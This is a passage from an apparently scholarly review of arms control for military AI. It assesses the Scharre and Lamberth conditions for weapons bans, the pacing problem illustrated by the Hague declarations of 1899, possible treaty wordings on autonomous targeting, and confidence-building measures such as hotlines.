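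The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Crootof thought it would be hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon do not join, but Scharre and Lamberth class both bans as "generally successful, with some exceptions". They also warned in 2022 that Russia's neighbours might regret giving up mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. This fits the model well, since mines had become more valuable to them and Russia had never been bound. But these countries had kept to the ban for years without reciprocity from Russia, so fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why they complied.

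### Prediction or description

Scharre and Lamberth summarise their history in a table of 44 attempts at arms control, taken from Scharre's doctoral thesis. The table runs from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to an arms-reduction treaty of 2011. They class six attempts as failures, three as short-lived and three as having unknown results. About 30 others succeeded at least in part or for a time.

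That success rate is surprisingly high for something the paper calls the exception, probably because the table includes only weapons that someone tried to limit. A full test would also need weapons that states never seriously tried to limit, such as machine guns and tanks, which are missing from the table.

The table records each measure's legal status, type, motive and result, but it does not rate the weapon's military value, the rule's clarity or any of the model's other conditions. Readers therefore cannot check whether the successes score higher than the failures. The conditions are assessed in the paper's case histories, which were written with the outcomes already known. Horribleness is the hardest condition to judge independently. Police forces regularly use expanding bullets, which are banned in war, and the paper itself says that the process by which people come to see a weapon as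 inhumane is "not always logical". The explanation is circular if the main evidence that a weapon seemed horrible is that states banned it.

Scharre and Lamberth also account for most exceptions to the model. For example, simple rules do better than complicated ones, but the American and Soviet missile treaties were complicated and worked for decades. They explain that only two parties had to agree and that the limits applied in peacetime. This is plausible, but a model with this many conditions can explain almost any result after the fact.

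Still, the model leads to at least one testable claim, that complete bans survive war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The rules on submarines and aerial bombing and the 1980 mine rules support this, but the crossbow ban and the 1899 gas declaration show that a ban on use can fail too. It is best used as a checklist of what could go wrong. It cannot give the probability that a particular limit will succeed.

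### Three military uses of AI

Scharre and Lamberth did not rate particular uses of AI. If we apply their conditions to three of them, the results are roughly as follows:

| Condition | Autonomous weapons that target people | Automated nuclear launch | Software that advises on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Uncertain, but probably rising | Low for a state whose forces can survive a first strike | High, and armed forces already use it |
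| Perceived horribleness | High among campaigners, though the wounds are ordinary | Very high | Low, because a person gives the order |
| Clarity | Fair: "no machines that hunt people" is simple, but the definition is disputed | Good for the launch order, poor for the warning systems behind it | Poor: nobody can easily say how much advice is too much |
| Ability to comply | Doubtful if one drone can attack both vehicles and people | Good, because launch authority is centralised | Doubtful when staff are short of time |
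| Ability to verify | Poor | Very poor | Very poor |
| States needed | Many, and armed groups matter too | Nine | Many |
| Reciprocity | Strong between similar armies, weak against an enemy without the weapons | Hardly needed, since each state has its own reasons to avoid an accident | Weak, because an enemy cannot see a violation |
| Precedent | The landmine ban | National pledges to keep people in control | Very little beyond general duties in the law of war |

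Automated nuclear launch looks like the best candidate for a limit, even though rivals could hardly ever verify compliance. A government that does not want a machine to start a nuclear war has little to gain by cheating. But for the same reason, the limit might not change much. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate the launch decision anyway. It puts more weight on the risk that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could lead people to decide on war, and a ban on automated launch would not prevent any of these.

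Targeting advice is the worst candidate for a ban. It is very useful, it does not seem especially horrible, and a violation would happen out of sight in a headquarters. Weapons that target people fall somewhere in between. Crootof noted that a bullet from a robot sentry does the same damage as one from a human sentry. Campaigners therefore have to persuade governments that letting a machine decide to fire is horrible in itself, which is harder than showing people what a landmine does.

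### Why AI is difficult, and why narrow limits might work

AI meets two of the feasibility conditions poorly. Its civilian uses spread it to many actors, and its boundaries are too unclear for a simple rule. Scharre and Lamberth add that many armed forces believe AI will transform warfare. Even if the belief is mostly hype, it makes them reluctant to rule anything out.

The paper does not treat these problems as fatal. Submarines and aircraft also depended on a general-purpose technology, the internal combustion engine, and states tried to limit both. They knew what a submarine was and did not have to restrict civilian engines. The paper attributes the failure of these limits to the way the weapons worked in war. This is a good reason not to dismiss limits on AI just because it has civilian uses. The comparison is more convincing for a drone, which is a physical object like a submarine, than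 for an AI system that gives advice on a screen.

Code is harder to inspect than hardware because a weapon with forbidden software can look identical to one without it. An inspector who examined the code might learn how to defeat the weapon, so governments have a good reason to refuse inspections, as Ford expected they would. Ford also worried that a state could change its weapons after an inspection. This problem is much more serious for code, because a state can update thousands of weapons quickly, while building new missiles takes time. Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that would report every change and chips that hold code nobody can alter. They warn that an ordinary update just before a war could trigger an alarm and be mistaken for a violation.

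They therefore suggest basing limits on things that outsiders can see. If states worry about swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how the software works. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads. But armed forces would have to give up much more under such a rule, including drones that people steer. Russia and Ukraine now rely heavily on these drones, so the proposal is probably less attractive to states than it was in 2022.

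The 2023 version puts more hope in the advanced chips needed to train the largest AI models, which the United States had just restricted from export to China. But it acknowledges that a trained model needs far less computing power to run and can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. The American export controls are also a way to deny a rival the technology, and they do not show that two rivals can agree to hold back.

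### Maas's lessons from nuclear weapons

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, was more hopeful about arms control than Crootof or Watts. He compared AI with nuclear weapons and argued that institutionalised norms can slow the spread of a technology and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The comparison also led him to warn that many military uses of AI will remain prone to accidents that human control cannot reliably prevent.

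McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some people find the nuclear comparison useful for understanding competition over AI, while others think it distracts from what is new. He also notes that several nuclear treaties have recently collapsed.

The nuclear case strongly supports the claim about norms. When the non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, but today there are nine. But nuclear weapons are very difficult to build, and Scharre and Lamberth think this explains much of the treaty's success. A similar but voluntary agreement on missile technology has struggled with the rapid spread of drones, which are much easier to make. Military AI is closer to drones than to nuclear weapons in how difficult it is to make.

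Norms could still reduce demand for a weapon, as the norm against chemical weapons seems to have done. States have not yet written a specific norm on autonomous weapons into any binding rule, so the record since 2019 is not a real test of Maas's claim. It does suggest that getting a norm into an institution may be the hardest part.

Social scientists call a network of recognised experts with shared knowledge and policy aims an "epistemic community". AI researchers formed something like one when they campaigned against autonomous weapons, most visibly with the open letter of 2015. Some had experience in arms control. Stuart Russell, who had worked on verification for the nuclear test ban, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Human Rights Watch asked him in 2013 to join its campaign, but also that the United States and Russia together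 prevented any discussion of a binding instrument.

Experts helped to start a debate but did not produce an agreement. Maas wrote only that organised experts can "catalyze" arms control. Unlike the scientists who advised the nuclear-test negotiators, the AI researchers had no official role and no technical solution comparable to the seismic monitoring of nuclear tests. If someone invented a reliable way to inspect code without revealing it, experts might have more influence, because they could offer governments a tool that governments need.

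Maas's warning about accidents uses an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that serious accidents are "normal" in some systems. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody fully foresees, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because they add parts that can interact.

In November 1979, for instance, data from a training program appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked other sensors, found nothing and called off the alert within minutes. The example supports both sides, because a complex system failed in a way nobody had planned for, but people caught the error because they had independent information and a little time.

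People do not always catch such errors. In 1988 an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that Aegis may have contributed, even though it was in a semi-autonomous mode. The US Navy and other navies kept using it. This supports Maas's view that assurances of meaningful human control are largely inadequate, at least if control means only that a person approves the shot.

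Some researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control dispute Perrow's theory. They found that well-run organisations can operate dangerous systems with very few accidents. The theory is also hard to refute because it predicts that an accident will happen eventually. But both sides agree that time and slack make systems safer, and armed forces often want AI because it saves time. Maas's warning therefore applies most strongly to weapons that react to each other at machine speed, and less to targeting advice, unless staff approve each proposal within seconds.

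Accidents can also undo arms control. In August 1940, when Britain and Germany were both trying to avoid bombing each other's cities, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered attacks on London, and the restraint ended. An autonomous weapon that broke a rule because of a software error could have the same effect, and the other side would find it even harder to tell whether the attack was deliberate.

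### Anderson and Waxman's alternative to a ban

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail. They expected autonomy to arrive gradually, as engineers automated one function after another, with no obvious point at which a permitted weapon became a prohibited one. States that saw an advantage in the weapons would be tempted to keep them, and the least scrupulous would ignore a ban. They also thought a ban could lead to avoidable deaths if machines eventually proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians.

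Their alternative was to develop the existing law of war. States would review each new weapon, publish their policies and gradually agree on common standards. The United States would take the lead and be more open about how it applied the law.

Campaigners rejected this reasoning. Human Rights Watch (2016) listed 16 arguments that critics had made in defence of the technology or against a ban, and tried to rebut each. Crootof agreed with Anderson and Waxman that a ban was unlikely but worried about leaving the law to develop through practice. International law mostly reacts to what states have already done, so without deliberate rule-making it might come to describe whatever armed forces chose to do with the weapons. She proposed a treaty or other intentional regulation of their use. More recently, Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen has described AI weapons as "too diffuse to ban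 outright, too consequential to ignore". She includes adapting existing law among the options and warns that states may otherwise wait for a catastrophe.

Anderson and Waxman were right that states would not adopt a ban soon. The instrument that states promised in 2026 is also closer to their approach, since it should explain how existing law applies. But their gradual alternative has also made little progress. Most states keep their weapon reviews secret, and the Geneva experts took until 2026 to agree on fairly general measures. The states that resisted a treaty were often just as reluctant to accept detailed standards. A gradual approach also has no deadline, so it is harder to tell when it has failed.

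Scharre and Lamberth's history raises another problem for this approach. Existing law mostly regulates how armed forces use a weapon, and such rules worked badly for submarines and the bombing of cities. If a weapon is too useful for states to ban, armies may also find it too useful to restrain during a war. Anderson and Waxman could answer that technology can improve compliance. For example, precision-guided bombs later made it much easier to hit a factory without destroying the streets around it. Autonomous weapons would similarly need software that can reliably recognise a civilian or a surrendering soldier, and commanders willing to use it even when it makes the weapon slower.

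## Whether rules can keep pace with military innovation

The conditions under which states give up a weapon, such as low military value and a clear rule, can change while diplomats are negotiating. Technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. It looks especially serious for military AI because a developer can update software within days, while a treaty can take a decade or more. Some writers concluded that arms control had little chance of keeping up. Others thought careful wording, or a procedure for revising a treaty, could keep the rules useful.

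### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why it is hard to choose when to regulate a new technology, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. At first the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Emerging AI governance for international security*, also wrote that technologies get harder to control as they develop, and gave the rapid progress of AI as an example.

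Scharre and Lamberth saw advantages and drawbacks in restricting a weapon early. Armed forces do not yet depend on a weapon that is still in development, and few officials have a stake in defending it. But governments also don't know how useful the weapon would be, so they hesitate to give it up, and they may not appreciate how terrible it is until someone uses it, as happened with poison gas and nuclear weapons.

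The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because people can learn about a weapon's dangers before armies come to depend on it. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. In early 1995, two types of laser that could blind people were on sale, and ministries began to take the danger seriously, though no army relied on the lasers yet. The United States cancelled its programme, and states adopted the ban the same year.

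At an Oxford seminar, the researcher Neil Renic distinguished three stages at which states can regulate a weapon: before anyone has used it in battle, while it is new and not yet widespread, and after it has been widely used for a long time. States banned blinding lasers just before their first use in battle. Autonomous weapons that rely on AI are probably now in the middle stage, when evidence of their effects exists and some armies could still do without them. This stage may be short for AI, since a software update can give thousands of existing drones a new ability at once.

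### The pessimist's argument

The pessimist's case against a treaty on military AI has three premises:

1. Military AI changes faster than states can write treaties.
2. A treaty fixes its categories at the time of writing.
3. States will use any valuable new system that falls outside those categories.

If all three are true, a treaty will soon restrict only weapons that nobody wants any more.

The premise about speed is more convincing for software than for hardware. Navies still use an automatic gun that entered service in 1980, and a definition written that year would still fit it. Software changes much faster, and armed forces have unusual reasons to adopt it quickly. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, contrasts them with civilian professions, where practitioners often prefer methods they know and doctors may be liable for harm if they rely on AI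 outputs that are not yet standard practice. In war, even a marginal advantage is valuable, especially in speed. Another difficulty, according to Kruck, is that private companies drive much of the innovation in military AI, and even the United States has struggled to control it. A government that cannot fully control its own suppliers will find it hard to make reliable promises to other governments.

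Treaties are not always slow. By 1867, manufacturers had developed rifle bullets that exploded on contact with soft surfaces such as the human body. Russia called a conference, and in 1868, 19 states signed a declaration against them. The ban on blinding lasers took nine years, and campaigners spent much of that time convincing governments that the problem was real. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have taken longer than that without producing a treaty, but the states that oppose binding rules would probably have opposed them even if the technology had developed more slowly. Slow progress on a treaty is therefore partly a sign of disagreement among states.

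### How new technology disrupts a rule

Maas examined the premise about fixed categories in *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (*Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*, 2019). He thought the international debate focused too much on autonomous weapons, only one of the troubling things that military AI might make possible. Rules that protected only meaningful human control over those weapons might therefore become outdated as soon as the technology changed. He asked how states could write rules that would withstand future developments or adapt to them.

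The article distinguishes two ways innovation can disrupt international law. In direct disruption, a new capability does not fit the categories of existing rules. For example, rules about weapons do not cover software that proposes targets, even if that software largely determines whom an army attacks.

In indirect disruption, the old categories may still fit, but new capabilities can change the risks or what states want. A treaty might successfully limit single drones while the main danger moves to large groups of machines that react to each other in unexpected ways. A government may readily renounce a weapon that doesn't work, then regret it when engineers make it work. Its values can change too, for instance if officers who have used targeting software for years stop seeing anything wrong with approving its proposals in seconds.

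The distinction matters because better definitions help only against direct disruption. A treaty can define a weapon perfectly and still fail if its members later decide they need the weapon. The pessimist's argument is mostly about categories, so it may understate the problem.

Maas also considered objections to writing rules for future technology. He noted that regulators have often "jumped the gun" on inventions they wrongly thought were imminent. Premature rules can waste diplomatic effort and may describe weapons that nobody ever builds. Maas compared the strengths and weaknesses of several approaches, considering whether each would help to keep military AI lawful, ethical, stabilising and safe, but did not offer a definitive blueprint. These aims can conflict. For example, a precise definition makes it easier to say what is lawful today but is more likely to miss the next system that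 threatens stability.

His later work gives a clearer recommendation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay that discusses his book on global AI governance, reports that he is sceptical of banning AI techniques because they either also have civilian uses or do not correspond neatly to particular harms. He would rather focus on capabilities, meaning what a system can do. This is a reason not to define military AI by neural networks or other current methods, since a developer may achieve the same capability with a different method.

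### What the delegates of 1899 foresaw

The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 is the best historical test of the pessimist's argument because its delegates tried to regulate weapons that were new or did not yet exist. They adopted declarations on explosives dropped from balloons, shells that spread gas, and bullets that expand in the body. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the delegates correctly identified these weapons as problems but based the rules on assumptions that turned out to be false.

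The gas declaration prohibited "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Nobody had yet developed such shells, and the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that nobody could yet prove they were inhumane. The delegates foresaw gas warfare but assumed that the gas would be delivered by shell. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the text did not mention. The phrase "sole object" left another gap, because a shell containing both gas and ordinary explosive arguably had two objects.

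The loophole probably mattered less than it seems to, although this looks like a clear case of direct disruption. Armies on both sides soon fired gas in shells as well, which the declaration did cover. If the delegates had written "no gas", Germany would have lost a legal excuse but would still have wanted to break the stalemate on the Western Front. Germany's use of the excuse suggests that the rule had some influence on it, though not enough.

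The balloon declaration failed for a different reason. It banned launching explosives from balloons or by similar new methods, which was broad enough to include aeroplanes four years before the Wright brothers flew one. But the ban lasted only five years. Delegates disliked balloons because bombs dropped from them were inaccurate, and they expected airships would soon drop them more accurately.

By the time states discussed renewing the ban in 1907, their interests had changed. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewal. Britain had refused to join the ban in 1899 but now supported it because it feared aircraft would threaten its naval superiority. Too few states ratified the renewal for it to have much effect. This was indirect disruption, and no better definition would have prevented it.

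The 1907 conference prohibited attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", which covers every aircraft invented since. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the delegates of 1899 had not fully anticipated how futile it would be to defend against air attack. This made the word "undefended" a poor guide, because a city with guns and searchlights could lose its protection under the rule and still be unable to stop the bombers.

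### Naming a purpose

Scharre and Lamberth concluded from this history that a rule on a future weapon should name what the weapon is intended to do. States can put complicated technical exceptions into a treaty on an existing weapon, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions, because they know what they are describing. They are unlikely to predict the details of a weapon that does not yet exist. The laser protocol names the intended purpose by prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently, so engineers cannot escape it by changing a laser's power or wavelength.

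The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes a similar approach. It covers every toxic chemical not intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, so a newly invented nerve agent is illegal from the start.

This advice seems right, but there is little evidence for it. The laser protocol is the only clear example of an early rule of this kind that has held, and it might have held anyway because armies did not need the weapon. The chemical convention came after decades of experience with gas. The declaration of 1868 is evidence against the advice, because its ban on explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams is highly technical, yet states have mostly left it unchallenged.

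Rules based on a weapon's purpose can create loopholes too. The phrase "sole object" referred to purpose, and it weakened the gas declaration. A state can always say that it intended something else, and its rivals can examine a weapon more easily than a motive. General-purpose AI makes this problem worse, because a model's developer may have no particular military purpose in mind, and an army can give the model a new purpose by changing its instructions.

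### Three wordings tested on one change of technology

An example shows how much a rule's wording can achieve. Suppose that in 2015 states had wanted to stop machines from seeking out and attacking people, and had in mind a munition that flies over an area and attacks anyone who matches a stored target profile.

Ten years later, an army connects a general-purpose AI model, the kind that also translates and writes code, to a fleet of ordinary drones. An officer types an instruction to stop anyone who tries to cross a bridge. The model reads the drones' video and some intercepted messages, decides who is trying to cross, and sends a drone to attack. In a more cautious version, the model sends each proposed attack to the officer, who has a few seconds to approve it.

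States could have written their rule in at least three ways:

- **A banned device:** no munition may attack people by comparing sensor readings with a stored target profile.
- **A banned effect:** no system may attack people on its own.
- **A required human role:** a person who understands the reasons for an attack must approve each target.

| Wording | Pre-programmed munition | Model that directs drones itself | Model that proposes targets |
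|---|---|---|---|
| Banned device | Covered | Probably not covered: there is no stored profile, and the drones are ordinary | Not covered |
| Banned effect | Covered | Covered | Not covered, since the officer gives the order |
| Required human role | Covered, because nobody approves the particular target | Covered | Covered, and the army breaks the rule if the officer does not understand the proposal |

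The ban on a device fails in the way the pessimist predicts. States could amend it to mention general-purpose models, but they would have to amend it again after the next change in technology.

The ban on an effect still applies after the change because it does not depend on how the software works. Compliance gets harder, though, because a general-purpose model will receive instructions that nobody tried in advance, while engineers can test a fixed target profile fairly thoroughly. An army might sincerely but wrongly believe that a model told to attack only vehicles would never attack a person.

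A required human role covers all three systems, which is a strong argument for it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for meaningful human control by the US Department of Defense, beginning with the rapid development of large language models and other general-purpose AI. The word "understands" is the weak point of this wording. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for every proposal, but the explanation may not match how it arrived at the target, so the officer could approve an attack in good faith without understanding it.

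Large numbers of drones also make human control difficult. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, found that military swarms place heavy mental demands on their operators, that communications with the swarm can fail, and that some kinds of swarm are inherently unpredictable. A rule requiring one person to understand and approve every attack by a hundred drones would come close to banning large armed swarms. States investing in them would probably resist the rule or interpret it loosely.

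*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, recommends rules general enough to cover any weapon that processes sensor data to apply force to a target, with limits on how long and over how large an area it may operate. PAX wanted a treaty that would also cover unforeseen technology. Its wording would cover a pre-programmed munition and probably a model that directs camera-equipped drones, since cameras are sensors. It is less clear how the wording would apply to a model that chose targets from written reports and left the attack to a pilot.

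States can therefore write rules that outlast a particular device, and the premise about fixed categories is too strong. But the most durable wordings are also the most open to interpretation, so a government that dislikes a rule can read it in a way that lets it keep its weapons.

### What an early rule can leave behind

An early rule that fails can still help establish a later one. The 1868 declaration did not cover the dum-dum bullet, which the British began making near Calcutta in the 1890s, because the bullet expanded rather than exploded. The British government argued that the bullet was therefore legal, but had more trouble answering critics who said it violated the spirit of the declaration. Other states used the declaration to argue for the ban of 1899. Britain opposed the ban at first, partly because it wanted the bullets for colonial wars, and accepted it only in 1907, closing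 the loophole about 40 years after the declaration.

The law on gas developed in a similar way. After the 1899 declaration failed, states prohibited the use of gas in 1925. Trabucco describes how the 1993 convention also banned production, possession and transfer, and created an organisation with intrusive inspection powers.

Bombing is a harder case for defenders of early rules. In 1923 lawyers drafted rules for air warfare that prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted them. The League of Nations still cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963 when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977 states finally agreed on treaty rules for air attacks on land targets.

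These histories support the claim that failed rules can have later effects. They are weaker evidence that the rules were necessary, because the bombing of cities in the Second World War might have led to the 1977 treaty even if nobody had drafted rules in 1923. That treaty also came 70 years after the ban on bombing undefended towns, and most of the people the early rules should have protected died in between. A template that becomes useful so late hardly keeps pace with technology.

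For autonomous weapons, the period could be much shorter, because the Geneva experts have already written detailed text, which governments could take up after a shocking attack. The main risk is that governments will cite a weak early agreement as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

### Rules that expect revision

A treaty can also include a way to change itself. Maas's (2023) literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, lists many such methods. Some change the rules formally, for example by amending the treaty or adding protocols to a framework convention. Others keep the text but change its meaning, as when courts interpret an old word in light of new circumstances or state practice gradually creates customary law. Drafters can also choose neutral or deliberately ambiguous terms, include exceptions and flexibility clauses, or add non-binding guidance to a binding treaty.

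The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that revision can work. A 2018 attack in England used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the convention's list of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. Members added these agents to the list the following year. The convention's general prohibition already covered them, so the update only had to extend the inspection rules.

Built-in review helps less where every member has to agree, as the 2026 review conference on autonomous weapons showed. Reviews can even weaken a treaty. The five-year limit on the balloon ban was a primitive form of built-in review, and it let states abandon the rule just as bombing became practical. A safer design would keep the prohibition in force unless members agreed to change it, and limit reviews to the definitions and technical annexes. States might be less willing to join such a treaty, because they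 could not wait for it to expire.

Methods that bypass the treaty process can be faster. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) discuss military doctrine, procurement and training as rules that work alongside treaties, and a government can change all three by itself. Confidence-building measures may also be quicker to agree on than limits on weapons. But faster methods still need willing participants, and states may refuse even when no slow treaty process is involved. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* reports that in February 2026 the United States and China both refused to sign a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain.

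### AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Recent wars have confirmed much of what pessimists say about the speed of military innovation. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre expected military use of AI to be limited and incremental in the near term. By 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* could list systems already in service, from drone swarms to platforms for planning battles. One is the Lancet, a Russian munition that reportedly uses AI to find its own targets and that Russian forces have used widely in Ukraine.

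Language models have reached armed forces too. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that aims to give military planners AI assistance, decision-support tools and automated workflows. The group warns that armed forces may end up using systems they do not fully understand in settings they cannot fully control. Hardly anyone at the Geneva talks was thinking about software that could draft a battle plan when the experts adopted their principles in 2019.

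A programme can also move from one category to another. Project Maven began by interpreting drone footage and later contributed to decisions about lethal force, so a legal review of the early version would have covered little of what the later one did.

The evidence gives much less support to the claim that innovation defeated the rules. There was no treaty on autonomous weapons for the Lancet to bypass. If the reports about its targeting are right, it would also fit nearly every definition that states have seriously discussed since 2014, apart from China's very narrow one. States therefore had definitions they could have used to restrict such a weapon, but they did not agree to use them.

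cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a policy paper from a European think tank, makes the same argument about AI in targeting more generally. It draws on the wars in Gaza and Iran, among other cases, and blames governments that undermined or resisted the rules, rather than a technology that nobody could govern. Trabucco's list of legal obstacles is similar in this respect. It consists of unclear definitions, civilian uses, strategic rivalry and the difficulty of verification, and speed is not on it.

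Still, speed and reluctance are partly connected. Rapid progress gives each government a reason to wait, because it does not yet know which systems it would be giving up, and more reason to fear that a rival will get ahead in the meantime. Pace therefore probably contributed to the failure to restrict autonomous weapons, but mainly by changing what states wanted. The pessimist's original argument works better for advisory software, which spread without ever falling within the scope of the talks because they were about weapons.

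## Confidence-building measures: the concept and the case for applying it to AI

A government that will not give up a weapon may still be willing to tell its rivals when it plans to test it. Such steps are called confidence-building measures (CBMs). From about 2020, several scholars argued that CBMs could make military AI less dangerous even if the treaty talks in Geneva stayed deadlocked.

### What counts as a CBM

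*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), uses a UN definition of confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", avoid escalation, ease military tension and build trust between countries. A state can adopt a CBM alone or by agreement with others. Most CBMs are voluntary and have no legal force.

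In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre used four categories from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins:

- **Information-sharing and communication**, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise.
- **Inspection and observation**, as when foreign officers visit a base or watch an exercise.
- **Rules of the road** for military operations, such as how close one country's warships may come to another's.
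- **Limits on readiness and operations**, such as a cap on the size of exercises near a border.

Horowitz and Scharre treat arms control as related to CBMs but separate from them. Arms control restricts weapons or their use, while a CBM usually leaves the weapons in place and is meant to keep the other side from misreading their owner's actions. The two overlap in the last category, because a promise to keep armed drones out of a disputed valley also restricts their use.

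CBMs had little to offer humanitarian campaigners. A hotline may stop two governments from going to war over a drone's mistake, but it does nothing for a civilian the drone has attacked. Puscas also notes that CBMs do not address a conflict's root causes and need not limit a country's development of AI.

A UN expert group on outer space made another distinction in 2013, between CBMs that deal with capabilities and those that deal with behaviour. The distinction is useful for AI because a state can hardly show a rival what its software can do without revealing the software, while the rival can often see how a drone or an unmanned ship behaves.

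### From the hotline to Helsinki and Asia

The idea became prominent after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American and Soviet leaders came close to nuclear war and had no quick way to reach each other. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. Both governments accepted that they might still choose to go to war, but they wanted to avoid starting one through a misunderstanding. In 1972 they agreed on rules for naval encounters in the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

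The term "confidence-building measures" (CBMs) entered diplomatic language in 1975 at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe in Helsinki, where the 35 participating states agreed to exchange information, give notice of certain military activities and let others observe them. Later measures were more demanding. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, the Stockholm Document of 1986 contained the first CBMs that were both politically binding and verifiable. The Vienna Document of 1990 included on-site inspections, annual exchanges of military information and talks about defence planning.

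States also used CBMs outside Europe. India and Pakistan set up a hotline, and India and China agreed on a series of measures for their disputed border. Governments discussed measures for the South China Sea in the regional forum of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Horowitz and Scharre judge that these later CBMs had mixed effects. ASEAN works by consensus, as the Geneva talks do, and its members have struggled to turn dialogue into policy on contested issues.

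Other CBMs deal with particular technologies. Since 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information to reduce suspicion about each other's research. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, which had 135 members in 2020, states promise to give notice before launching ballistic missiles or space rockets and to report on their policies every year.

### The argument for CBMs on military AI

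Three works published in 2020 and 2021 made the main case: the studies by Persi Paoli and colleagues and by Horowitz and Scharre, and an article in the journal *Orbis* by Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Their shared argument has four premises:

1. Rival states have a common interest in avoiding a war that none of them intends.
2. Military AI makes such a war more likely, because it is fast, fails in unfamiliar conditions and makes intentions harder to read.
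3. Better information about what rivals have and what they mean to do makes such a war less likely.
4. States that refuse a treaty may still accept CBMs.

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney add that governments cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until armed forces have fought with it. Talking to rivals may help governments find out sooner and with less harm. However, based on the conditions that produced the early CBMs during the Cold War, the article concludes that similar measures will probably fail today unless states adapt them.

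Fear was one of the conditions behind the hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments. Military AI had caused nothing comparable when these scholars wrote.

### Shared interests and the record on cyberspace

Nuclear-armed rivals clearly share an interest in avoiding unintended war. This is less obvious in smaller disputes, and talks on cyberspace provide the strongest evidence against it.

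In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, which Persi Paoli and colleagues called the highest multilateral achievement to date on digital technology and security. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki conference, adopted two sets of cyber confidence-building measures, in 2013 and 2016. Regional measures include naming national contact points and consulting to avoid misperceptions.

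Horowitz and Scharre were much less impressed, writing that states had not agreed on basic definitions, that some wanted to escape any limits on their behaviour, and that the United States, China and Russia had no clear common interest. The two assessments differ partly because one is based on the number of agreements and the other on changes in states' conduct. Conduct is the better test here because a norm cannot prevent wars if states ignore it.

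But the cyber record may be a poor guide to some uses of AI. Most state hacking is deliberate spying or sabotage and depends on secrecy, so measures meant to prevent accidents do little to limit it. An autonomous patrol boat in disputed waters is more like the warships of 1972, because neither side wants it to collide with anything and both can watch it. The failure in cyberspace is therefore most discouraging for AI that helps armed forces hack or spy.

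Even there, governments that share an interest in avoiding war may not share an interest in lowering the risk of it. A government may benefit from leaving its rival unsure whether its own drones could open fire by themselves, because a rival that fears this will keep its distance.

### Speed, brittleness and unclear intent

The strategists' wider case against military AI already includes the dangers of machine speed and of software that fails outside its intended setting. Horowitz and Scharre add that commanders may be unable to recall a weapon. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that a drone can continue its mission after losing its radio link, but a drone without a link cannot receive news of a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which British and American troops fought because they had not heard that their governments had signed a peace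 treaty.

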